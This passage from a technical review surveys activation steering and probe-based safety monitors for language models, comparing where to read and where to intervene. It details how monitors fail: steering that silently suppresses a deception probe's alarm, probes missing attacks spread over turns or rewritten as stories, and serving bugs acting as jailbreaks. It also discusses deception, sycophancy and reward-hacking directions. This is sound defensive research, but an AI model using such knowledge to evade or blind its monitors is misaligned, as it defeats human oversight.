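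Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply most directly to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled Gemma Scope features with tags from Stack Exchange posts, so a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They then discarded features with little influence on the output and kept the 50 best matches. With these, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark but didn't match prompting.

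The selection favours the dictionary. AxBench required every method to steer toward whatever concept was on the list, while Jørgensen and Hansen steered toward concepts that already had a good feature. Someone who needs a model to stop flattering users can't settle for baseball. (They also tuned the strength for each feature separately and present this as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe tuning it for each concept.)

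Sparse features can also come from attention's query vectors, which heads compare with other positions to set their attention weights. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used such features to make answers fit a level of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning goals used in teaching. At the "Understand" level, this method scored 0.950, against 0.907 for a dense optimisation baseline and 0.752 for contrastive activation addition. Most of the lead over contrastive addition may therefore come from optimising the intervention rather than from the sparse features.

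The gaps between methods also depend on how much damage to the output a comparison allows. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* rescored AxBench with minimum ratings for fluency and instruction-following. A minimum of 1.0 out of 2 had almost no effect. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.5 cut the strongest method's gain over the unsteered model by 119 percentage points and contrastive activation addition's by 34, but had almost no effect on two methods that barely changed the text. The ranking stayed the same at every threshold with enough data, but the strongest method's lead shrank.

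### Side effects on other safety behaviour

Fluency scores don't reveal whether an intervention against one problem has caused another. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 17 datasets that cover areas such as bias, social behaviour, reasoning and moral judgment. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the typical size of the changes on the n datasets outside the target area:

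entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (steered score − normal score)² )

Improvements raise entanglement as much as harms do, and the average can hide a serious change. If steering lowers one of 15 scores by 40 points and does not change the others, entanglement is only about 10.

The next table shows each method's improvement on its target divided by its entanglement. The three numbers in each cell are for Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

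| Method | Where it changes activations | Less hallucination | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, with ablation | Layer inputs and both sublayer outputs, every layer | -0.66, 0.31, 0.49 | 5.22, 5.46, 6.76 |
| Affine concept editing | Input of one layer | -0.96, 0.32, 1.16 | 2.00, 4.08, 2.09 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Input of one layer, after the instruction | 0.04, 0.77, 0.23 | -0.41, 4.14, -0.05 |
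| Principal component | Input of one layer | -0.79, 1.71, 0.57 | 1.77, 2.12, 5.18 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Several layers | -0.31, 0.19, 0.89 | 7.05, 1.40, 8.70 |

A negative ratio means that the target behaviour got worse, because entanglement can't be negative. Siu and colleagues instead read it as a sign that side effects outweigh the benefit. Four of the five methods have negative ratios for hallucination in Gemma, so they increased hallucination when they were meant to reduce it. The improvements in bias were all below 20%, and some of the ratios are high partly because the side effects were very small. The methods differ in operation as well as site, so we can't tell from the table which site causes fewer side effects.

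Reasoning scores hardly moved under any intervention (entanglement stayed below 2%). The largest changes were in social behaviours such as sycophancy and in moral and political judgments. A team that checks a steered model only on a reasoning benchmark would miss these changes. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Qwen, reducing implicit bias sometimes increased explicit bias.

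By default, Siu and colleagues kept only settings that changed the model's predictions little on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which changes activations only when the prompt appears relevant. It generally reduced hallucination more than the default did, with only slightly more entanglement on average. But steering against one kind of hallucination still made Llama much more biased and less likely to refuse harmful requests. Conditional steering also did badly on bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set its trigger.

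### Variation between prompts

An intervention can work on average and still fail on many prompts. If steering shifts a behaviour score by 1 on average, and the effects across prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the score moves the wrong way on about 16% of prompts. With a standard deviation of 2, it does so on 31%.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on contrastive activation addition, finds that steering is much more reliable for some behaviours than for others. Its effect also varies widely between prompts, and some respond in the opposite direction. Seven vectors trained on differently formatted prompts had highly correlated effects, although their directions could differ substantially, so changing the format of the training prompts is unlikely to make steering reliable for a behaviour where it works badly.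 Earlier work traced much of the variation between prompts to the answer tokens. A vector built from multiple-choice questions can partly encode a preference for one answer token, and shuffling the option letters would reveal this.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering still works when the context changes. It set each method's strength on calibration data and kept it fixed for every later test, as a deployed system would have to. All methods steered the residual stream, and all questions were multiple choice. Contrastive activation addition raised accuracy on refusal questions in all four models in the main results, from 0.66 to 0.78 in Llama-2-7B-chat, from 0.68 to 0.76 in the 13B version, from 0.74 to 0.82 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.32 to 0.54 in Gemma-7B. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests 50 questions per test. If so, the gains of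 0.08 are four questions each, and only Gemma's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce.

When Ding and colleagues wrapped the hallucination questions in a role-play prompt, their control score for the same method in Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 0.78 to 0.67. The score was 0.59 without steering or role-play, so role-play removed more than half of the gain from steering, unless it also lowers the unsteered score. In Gemma-7B, the score fell only from 0.80 to 0.75.

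*IDEEA* treats using one fixed vector for every prompt as a central weakness, and instead computes a different vector for each input. This could reduce the number of prompts on which behaviour moves the wrong way, but it makes the choice of site more important because, as Adila and colleagues explain, the vector can depend only on what its own site contains. With either kind of vector, a developer should measure the effect on each prompt and report the share of prompts on which behaviour got worse alongside the average effect.

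## When the best place to read is not the best place to write

Researchers often use probe accuracy to choose where to steer, as Shah and colleagues did with layers and Genadi and colleagues did with attention heads. But a probe can use any information in an activation, while later layers may use only part of it.

### A readable signal that the model ignores

Suppose an activation is h = (y, y), where y is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the rest of the model reads only the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate has an AUROC of 1, but setting that coordinate to zero or adding 10 to it does not change the model's answer.

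*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports that Gemma 2 2B usually made up an answer when asked about invented places such as "Norlandia", although a linear probe perfectly separated invented entities from real ones from layer 5 onwards. The difference-of-means direction was also a perfect detector, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. A second detection direction came from the model's output weights for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately". Removing this direction from the residual stream barely changed the predicted next token, but adding it cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, so the title slightly overstates the failure of control in this case.

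For output format, the same direction worked for both reading and writing. It separated answers wrapped in markdown code fences from plain JSON, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every answer. This direction was the difference between the output weights of the two possible opening tokens, so adding it acted almost directly on the choice of first token.

The experimenters tried and failed to predict steerability from the angle between a detection direction and a steering direction, without running the model. The cosine between the output-weight detection direction and a refusal direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models, yet Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented entity, while Gemma 2 2B made up most of its answers.

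### Three tests of a direction

| Test | What the experimenter does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Scores new examples with w·x | The information is linearly readable at this site |
| Addition | Adds αv and measures behaviour | A push along the direction is enough to change behaviour |
| Removal | Replaces x with x - (x·u)u and measures behaviour | The behaviour depends on this part of the activation |

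A monitor needs only a direction that passes the detection test, but an intervention needs one that passes the addition or removal test, depending on how it changes the activations.

The addition test can be too easy to pass, because a long enough vector may change behaviour by a route the model never normally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) scaled a steering vector to the size of the natural change in activations between tasks. At that size, the vector had almost no effect at the tested layer, but at the much larger conventional size it changed the answers in both Llama and Qwen. Equally large comparison vectors in other directions did nothing in Llama, so the direction mattered there, but several affected Qwen. Besides random directions, a run at strength zero is a useful control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses one to catch differences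 between the steering software and the software that produced the original answers.

The removal test can make information look deleted when it is still present, or unimportant when the model relies on it. *Refit the Probe* removed a probe's direction from small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking parity, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, so the removal had not deleted the information. On two of the three tasks, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed, which made the information look unimportant. *Refit the Probe* then repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction, up to 100 times. The models lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

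On the third task, bracket counting, removing one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third, even though a new probe could still read the count perfectly. The example h = (y, y) explains both results. A probe can use either copy of y, and removing that copy breaks the model only if the model reads it too. Refitting a probe after the removal is quick and shows whether the information is gone.

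Even when a direction passes the removal test, the features most similar to it may not be the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a truth probe's direction at layer 20, which changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 sparse-autoencoder features most aligned with the probe changed behaviour on 6.8% of statements. Removing another set of 16, chosen for both alignment and estimated effect on the output, changed it on 12.1%.

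*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) applies the removal test to a form of sycophancy. Models answered trivia questions, and a simulated user then objected. The direction was the average within-question difference between activations before the model gave in and activations before it held firm. The table shows how often models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and how removing the direction from the whole residual stream changed that rate.

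| Model | AUROC | Normal rate | Change, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | -2.1 | -5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | -4.8 | -8.3 to -1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | -2.0 to +4.8 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction has a causal role. Three models are too few to establish this, and the smallest model's interval includes the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes an effect of that size, though the steering software made Llama repeat itself in 13% of answers. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction left almost three quarters of the behaviour in place.

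Hallucination seems especially hard to correct this way. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tried to reduce medical hallucinations by changing selected neurons, the first principal component and a difference-of-means direction, and none of them worked. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered models of several designs and sizes along probe directions and corrected 0% of hallucinations. One likely reason is that a correct answer requires a fact the model may not have, which a steering vector can't supply. A hallucination monitor therefore needs another response to an alarm, such as having the model decline to answer or look the fact up.

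### Reading harmfulness and writing refusal

Refusing takes at least two steps, because the model has to represent the request as harmful and then produce words of refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured where each step happens in 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They read the instruction-tuned models at the position that predicts the first token of the answer, and the base models at the last input token.

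Their first measure is the AUROC of a probe trained to tell harmful from harmless prompts. They train separate probes on the attention output and the MLP output of every layer.

The second is the gain in separability, which is how much easier the two kinds of prompt are to tell apart in the residual stream once a sublayer has added its output:

attention gain = AUROC(x_mid) - AUROC(x)

MLP gain = AUROC(x_next) - AUROC(x_mid)

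A sublayer output can have a high AUROC and no gain, if it only repeats what the stream already contained.

The third measure, the refusal writing score, requires a way to read refusal from an unfinished computation. Weng and colleagues take the residual stream h at any point and apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix, as if no layers remained. This gives a score z, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The refusal evidence is then

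R(h) = log Σ_r e^(z_r) - log Σ_c e^(z_c)

where r runs over tokens that typically begin a refusal and c over tokens that begin a compliant answer. The writing score of a sublayer is the change in R when its output joins the stream, so the MLP's score is R(x_next) - R(x_mid).

In an example with one refusal token and one compliance token, their logits on a harmful prompt are 2 and 5 before an MLP acts, so R is -3. Afterwards the logits are 4 and 3, so R is 1 and the MLP's writing score is 4. If the same MLP scores 0.5 on harmless prompts, its harm-selective writing is 3.5. Weng and colleagues report this difference. The writing scores of all attention and MLP layers add up to the total change in R from the embedding to the final stream, because each layer's score is measured from the value of R after the previous layer.

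| Measure | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC, averaged over layers | Higher in all 36 models | Lower in all 36 |
| Gain in separability | Positive, mostly in early layers | Near zero or slightly negative |
| Net refusal writing, instruction-tuned models | Lower in all 18 | Higher in all 18 |
| Pairs in which post-training raised net writing | 12 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Negative writing divided by positive, before and after post-training | 1.66, 1.20 | 0.78, 0.32 |
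| Positive writing toward refusal words, relative to control words, before and after | 0.77, 1.63 | 1.10, 4.20 |

Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, did not systematically improve them. The largest change was in how strongly the MLPs pushed toward refusal when a prompt was harmful. A high score from a harmfulness probe therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

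Attention's lead in separability comes partly from the transformer's design. In an instruction-tuned model, the position just before the answer usually holds a fixed token from the chat template. Its embedding is the same for every prompt, so a probe on it can do no better than chance. Only attention can bring information about the request to that position, so the early gains in separability must come from attention.

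The probe result also seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that MLP outputs were best for detecting chemical-weapons conversations. But Weng and colleagues averaged AUROC over layers, so weak early MLP layers lower the MLP's score, while He and colleagues' probes read every layer at once and pooled over many tokens. An average over layers doesn't identify the best available probe, which is what a monitor's developer cares about.

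### How late is refusal written?

In the median model, the last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of positive MLP refusal writing before post-training and 64% afterward. This seems to strongly favor intervening late, but two things weaken the case.

In the original comparison, the base and instruction-tuned models received different prompt formats. Weng and colleagues repeated it on six pairs, giving both models the same plain text and reading at the same token. Post-training still increased MLP writing in all six pairs, but the share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two. That share rose from 21% to 61% in Gemma 3 12B and fell from 25% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The shift to late layers therefore depends on the prompt format as well as on training.

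The score may also favour late layers, because it reads the stream through the output vocabulary. A middle layer may represent "refuse this" along a direction that later layers still have to turn into words, and the score would then credit only the layer that does the translation. Weng and colleagues tried three other sets of refusal and compliance words in three models. MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and word set, including the original set, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of words. But the score uses the same output vocabulary for every set, so none of them tests for this bias.

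### Blocking the path from attention to the MLPs

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the two steps are connected. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones and ran each pair as follows:

1. Run the harmless prompt normally and record the refusal evidence at the end, S_clean.
2. Run it again, but replace the attention outputs at a few layers with those from the harmful prompt. Call the result S_patched.
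3. Repeat step 2, but also reset the MLP outputs at selected layers, mostly later ones, to their values from step 1. Call this S_restored.

The share of the effect that the reset removes is

(S_patched - S_restored) / (S_patched - S_clean)

They also ran the experiment in reverse, putting attention outputs from harmless prompts into harmful ones. The table gives the results without reasoning. The last column shows how many of 100 harmless prompts the model refused in steps 1, 2 and 3.

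| Model | Share removed | Share removed, reverse | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | No clear effect to remove | 11, 24, 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 69% | 11, 39, 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82% | 87% | 14, 58, 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 11% | 29, 29, 31 |

In the first three models, much of what attention contributes to refusal passes through later MLPs. On 50 new pairs, resetting those MLPs removed 27% to 83% of the effect. As a control, resetting attention outputs at the same layers removed at most 19%, and in two models it increased the effect. The exact MLP layers mattered in Qwen3-8B, where resetting a random set of later layers removed only 30%. In Gemma, resetting a random set removed 74% to 84%, almost as much as resetting the chosen layers.

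Qwen3.5-9B doesn't fit the pattern, and the patches hardly changed the behaviour of any model tested with reasoning on. The evidence for this path is therefore good for three models with reasoning off, but weak in other cases.

### Refusal in reasoning models

Some models write out their reasoning before the visible answer, so a monitor can read during the reasoning or at the start of the answer. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, though less well in the middle than at either end. The MLPs wrote refusal only weakly at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, but much more strongly at the start of the answer, where the median was 16.8. With reasoning switched off, the figure for the MLPs at the start of the answer was 13.9, compared with -1.5 for attention.

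The score only measures support for words like "I" or "Sorry" as the next word. Halfway through a chain of reasoning, those words are unlikely whatever the model goes on to do, so low scores there don't show that the outcome is still undetermined. A monitor that uses this score has to read at the start of the answer, while a harmfulness probe can also run earlier.

### Different layers for detection and steering

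*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used one procedure to compare reading and writing for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Bajwa and Poesio trained on pairs of texts with and without each behaviour. For deception, the model began the same true statement in both texts, but the system prompt called the model honest in one and deceptive in the other. For high stakes, each pair contrasted a request with large consequences and a request with small ones. For sycophancy, a professor stated a false belief and the assistant either agreed with it or corrected it.

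They chose the detection layer by cross-validated AUROC and steered a block of five neighbouring layers. They computed the directions using difference of means or logistic regression.

| | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detection layer, of 32 | 12 | 20 | 19 |
| Best steering layers | 11–15 | 6–10 | 6–10 |
| Best detector on new data | Logistic regression, 0.722 | Logistic regression, 0.774 | Difference of means, 0.879 |
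| Best steering direction | Difference of means | Difference of means | Logistic regression with attention pooling |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best and difference of means steered best, which fits the earlier point that probe weights can be poor steering directions. Part of the difference in steering performance may also come from vector length. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each vector so that a strength of 1 closes the gap between the class averages. For a direction at an angle θ to the difference of means, this scaling can close the gap only along that direction, so the vector is cos θ times as long as the difference of means. A logistic-regression vector with a cosine of 0.3 would be less than a third as long.

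The sycophancy result probably arose because the two replies in each pair differed mainly in the last word or so, such as "Germany" or "Kyrgyzstan". Averaging over the reply diluted that difference, while attention pooling could concentrate on the right token. The best sycophancy detector was a difference-of-means probe on the last token, but Bajwa and Poesio didn't test steering with that direction, which might also have worked well.

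The steering layers need care as well. Bajwa and Poesio chose them by how far steering moved the model's judgement of a transcript. They asked the model whether the behaviour was present, took D = P(yes) - P(no), and calculated

effect = (D_steered - D_without) / (D_with - D_without)

where "with" and "without" refer to transcripts that do and don't show the behaviour. An effect of 1 means that steering moved the judgement all the way from one to the other. But they steered only the transcript's tokens and read the answer at a later token, so the change had to travel there through attention in the layers above. This favours early layers whatever the behaviour. Layers 6 to 10 may therefore not be the best place to change what the model does.

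The detection layers are also less exact than they look. For deception, cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20, and the rule picked the earliest of the best-scoring layers.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps for emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. The paper's layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layers | Best probe layer | Best steering layer |
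|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that steering works best once the emotion has a stable representation but before the model's choice of words is fixed. In Qwen, words for the emotion first became likely at around layer 23. Steering at the last layer leaves no later layers to process the change. They also proposed a formula that predicts the best steering layer from probe accuracy and the number of layers remaining. Although they fitted two parameters for each model to predict a single layer, the prediction for MiniCPM was still off by nine layers.

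Their headline figure, a 26-fold advantage for the better location, compares steering at four layers with steering at only the last. Comparing single layers is fairer and gives a factor of about seven, but the interval for the effect at the better layer just included zero. In MiniCPM, even steering at four layers had no clear effect, so we can conclude little from which layer steered it best. The results still give good reason to sweep steering layers separately from reading layers, starting near the middle of the model.

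### The model's judgement can change while its behaviour does not

Bajwa and Poesio also let the steered model write its own replies, which another model rated from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. On data unlike the training data, the two measures often disagreed:

- For high stakes, difference-of-means steering at strength 2 moved the judgement by 1.34, more than the full gap. The rating of the replies rose only from 1.7 to 2.4.
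- For deception in role-play, it moved the judgement by 0.35 and left the rating at 6.7.
- For sycophancy, at strength 1, the judgement moved the wrong way, by -0.92, while the rating jumped from about 1 to 9.4. Coherence fell to 4.2 out of 10, so much of that text was poor.

On high-stakes prompts like the training data, judgement and behaviour did move together, and the rating rose from 4.1 to 7.5.

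Each rating averages only 24 replies from a judge that nobody compared with human raters, so small differences mean little. The experimenters also chose the steering layers for their effect on judgement, which may partly explain why behaviour moved so little. They only tried to induce each behaviour in prompts that lacked it. A safety team usually wants to suppress behaviours such as deception or sycophancy, and these results don't show whether the same directions would do that. The results do show that asking a steered model about its transcript is a poor test of whether steering worked.

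### How an intervention corrupts a monitor

A system may run a monitor and an intervention at the same time. Suppose a deception probe reads the residual stream and raises an alarm when its score is above 2. A deceptive answer scores 4, which is a true alarm. A developer then subtracts a steering vector s upstream, with w·s = 3. If the layers in between don't respond to the change, the new score is

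w·(x - s) + b = 4 - 3 = 1

The alarm disappears, even if the answer is exactly as deceptive as before. Adding a vector can cause false alarms in the same way.

The damage depends on the kind of intervention. Subtracting the same vector every time lowers every score by 3, so the ranking stays the same and only the threshold is wrong. Conditional steering can also change the ranking. If the system steers only answers flagged as deceptive, the deceptive answer drops from 4 to 1, while an honest answer at 1.5 is unchanged and now ranks higher. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) uses both designs, subtracting a direction for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) either always or only when a gating score passes a threshold. If the gating score is computed from activations after the subtraction, the steering may lower that score below the gate's threshold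 and switch itself off.

Ablation can be worse. If it removes the probe's own direction at the point where the probe reads, w·x is zero for every input and the probe always gives the score b.

A probe on a later MLP output is partly protected because the vector added to the residual stream affects that output only by changing how the MLP responds. That change could still be large.

A lower score can also mean that the intervention worked. The developer can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone, and so has to change where the monitor reads, adjust its score or look at the model's behaviour.

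### Keeping the monitor reliable

The cleanest solution is for the probe to read at an earlier layer than any the intervention changes. The activations it reads then depend only on the text, even at later tokens, because attention in each layer draws on other positions only at that same depth. Steering can affect the probe's score only by changing which words the model generates. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) keeps reading and steering separate. A classifier first decides whether a prompt concerns shutting the model down. The system tries steering only after that decision, testing up to five strengths and using the smallest that meets its conditions.

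If the best detection layer comes after the steering layers, a probe that reads before steering can't use it. With Bajwa and Poesio's choices for high stakes, the probe would have to move from layer 20 to before layer 6. Alternatively, the monitor can run the finished text through the model again without steering and read at layer 20, which takes an extra pass but no extra generation.

Correcting the score is cheaper. In the example, the developer adds the 3 back and recovers the original 4. This is exact only if nothing between the write and the read responds to the vector. Otherwise the developer can run a sample of texts with and without steering and measure the average shift, though the shift will vary from text to text. It is also possible to remove the probe's direction from the steering vector in advance:

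s′ = s - (s·w / w·w) w

Then w·s′ = 0, so the new vector has no direct effect on the score. It still affects the score indirectly through other layers, and it may steer less well. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that its steering vectors changed how often jailbreaks succeeded by interfering with refusal. Removing their refusal component only partly restored the model's original safety, which is a reason for caution about such linear fixes.

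A corrected score estimates what the probe would have read without steering. That suits a monitor for harmful requests, because steering doesn't make the request less harmful. The correction doesn't suit a monitor that judges whether the steered answer is deceptive, because it would remove a real improvement in the answer along with the interference.

In that case the developer has to check behaviour independently, with an unsteered classifier or judge model that reads the final answer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) counts a steering direction as validated only if it reliably changes its target behaviour, and treats every other change as a side effect. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't a sufficient check. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a monitor tried to explain Qwen3-8B's changed choices from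 its reasoning. Steering the model lowered the share the monitor could explain from 90% to 63% on one set of coding tasks, but didn't lower it on another kind of task.

Probe scores and judged behaviour are most useful when compared on the same texts, with and without steering. If steering lowers the score but leaves the judged behaviour unchanged, the developer should suspect interference and recalibrate the threshold before relying on the monitor.

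## Choosing sites for a monitor in deployment

Most of the comparisons so far used saved activations, which researchers could study at leisure. A deployed monitor has to score live traffic in time to act on the result, and at an acceptable cost. These requirements can rule out a site before anyone trains a probe on it.

### The property and its labels

A team should first write down what counts as a positive example, because properties that sound alike can appear at different points in the text. A harmful request is complete when the user's message ends, but harmful help appears only after the model starts writing it. Sabotage by an agent (a model that acts by calling software tools) may consist of a single command among dozens of legitimate ones.

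The harmless examples need as much thought. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained harmfulness probes on the block outputs of four base models, using XSTest, whose harmless prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). On other benchmarks, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't, so they respond partly to how harmful a request sounds.

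A classifier trained only on the prompt text separated toxic requests from merely alarming ones with an AUROC of 0.64, while the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84. Training such a classifier on the same data takes minutes and shows how much the activations add beyond the text.

### When the alarm has to sound

If the monitor has to act before the model answers, it can read only the prompt. This is practical because the model processes the whole prompt before producing the first token of its answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The probes they tested read the residual stream at one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash.

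An attack can occupy only a few dozen tokens of a million-token prompt, so the researchers worked mostly on pooling. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. One linear probe uses mean pooling. Another takes the maximum of a moving average that gives half its weight to the current token. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, then combines attention pooling with window pooling over ten tokens. All figures are percentages.

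| Test prompts | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.5 | 13.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
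| Very long | 99.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3 | 5.4 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 14.2 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

Averaging hid almost every attack in a very long prompt. The moving average found those attacks but raised false alarms on three quarters of the harmless security conversations. The selected probe avoids both extremes, but it still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than 40% of those rewritten as stories. (Its lead over Flash on harmless security conversations is also less solid than it looks. The percentages imply a test set of 61 conversations, so the lead is five conversations.)

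Kramár and colleagues compared many ways of pooling but reported results for only one layer and one component. They list the lack of a comparison with every-layer probes as a limitation. Their results show that the middle of the residual stream works well enough for a monitor in Gemini, but they don't establish that it is the best site.

Some harm is visible only in the answer, for example when a user disguises a request as a riddle. The monitor then has to score the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes such a system, in which a linear probe scores every token. The system guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

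Training a probe for this job has a difficulty of its own, because each label applies to a whole exchange while the probe has to judge unfinished ones. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score on that paragraph toward a 50% probability of harm. Anthropic's researchers instead weighted the training error at each token in proportion to

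e^(z̄_t / τ)

where z̄_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ is 1. A token with a score of -4 then gets about a thousandth of the weight of one with a score of 3. A low score on the opening paragraph adds almost nothing to the training loss, even if the answer later turns harmful. A confident alarm on a harmless exchange adds a lot, which suits a monitor that cuts off the answer at its first alarm.

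In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a moving average, so it has to store only one number between tokens. Attention pooling can run almost as cheaply. Kramár and colleagues show that two running totals are enough. If token t has the score z_t and the attention weight e^(u·x_t), the monitor keeps

N_t = N_(t-1) + e^(u·x_t) z_t and D_t = D_(t-1) + e^(u·x_t)

and the pooled score so far is N_t / D_t. Attention pooling therefore doesn't have to wait for the end of a conversation, although a probe trained only on complete conversations may score unfinished ones badly.

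A monitor that runs after each completed answer or action can do more computation. The research organisation FAR.AI tested one for agents in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). After every tool call, the monitor adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fills in the answer "No." It records the probe's score, repeats this with "Yes.", and takes the difference between the two scores, which cancels any bias that comes from the context.

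The added question requires extra computation at every step. With Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models, it also makes the chat template drop the agent's earlier reasoning, so the software has to recompute the activations for any text after that reasoning. If a tool call could do damage, the software has to hold it until the score arrives.

### Which activations the serving software exposes

Block outputs are usually the easiest activations to get. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to run open models, returns them in a list called `hidden_states`. *Linear Probes Transfer* reports that in the library's Qwen2 and Llama code, this list contains the embedding followed by each layer's block output. The last entry has already passed through the final normalisation, so a probe trained on raw block outputs will misread it.

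The list doesn't include attention outputs or MLP outputs. To read those, a developer has to attach a hook, a small function that copies a vector at a chosen step. Software built for fast serving may not support hooks. It may also merge the addition at the end of a layer with the next normalisation, so the block output may never exist as a separate vector. Customers who use a model through a company's API usually can't read its activations.

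Before relying on any site, the team should run the same few hundred prompts through the research code and the serving code and compare the probe's scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that infrastructure bugs acted as effective jailbreaks during development, regardless of how good the classifiers were.

### What monitoring costs

A linear probe on a 4,096-number activation does one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 8,000 operations per token. A model with 8 billion parameters does about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token. The probe therefore increases the model's computation by about one part in two million. Separate probes at all three sites in each of 32 layers would increase it by 0.005%.

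Larger probes still add little compute. The largest in *Telling FIBS* is a small transformer with about 7 million parameters. It needs very roughly 100 million operations for each token it reads, about 0.3% of the compute needed by Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion of its parameters per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier on all the traffic of an 8-billion-parameter model would add about 50% to that model's compute.

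Copying activations off the accelerator can take far longer than scoring them there. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes about 8 kilobytes. Suppose an accelerator performs 400 trillion operations per second and sends data to ordinary memory at 50 gigabytes per second. The probe's arithmetic then takes about 20 picoseconds per token, while copying the vector out takes about 160 nanoseconds, or 8,000 times as long. Storing the block outputs of a 32-layer model for a million tokens takes 262 gigabytes, while the text itself takes a few megabytes. A production monitor should therefore compute its score on the accelerator and export only the score.

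Training a probe means going over the same activations many times, so developers must either store them or recompute them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* recommends recomputing them, because moving them out of the accelerator's memory took much longer than generating them again. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk. They attribute the difference to the number of layers, since Anthropic's probe reads every layer and theirs reads one.

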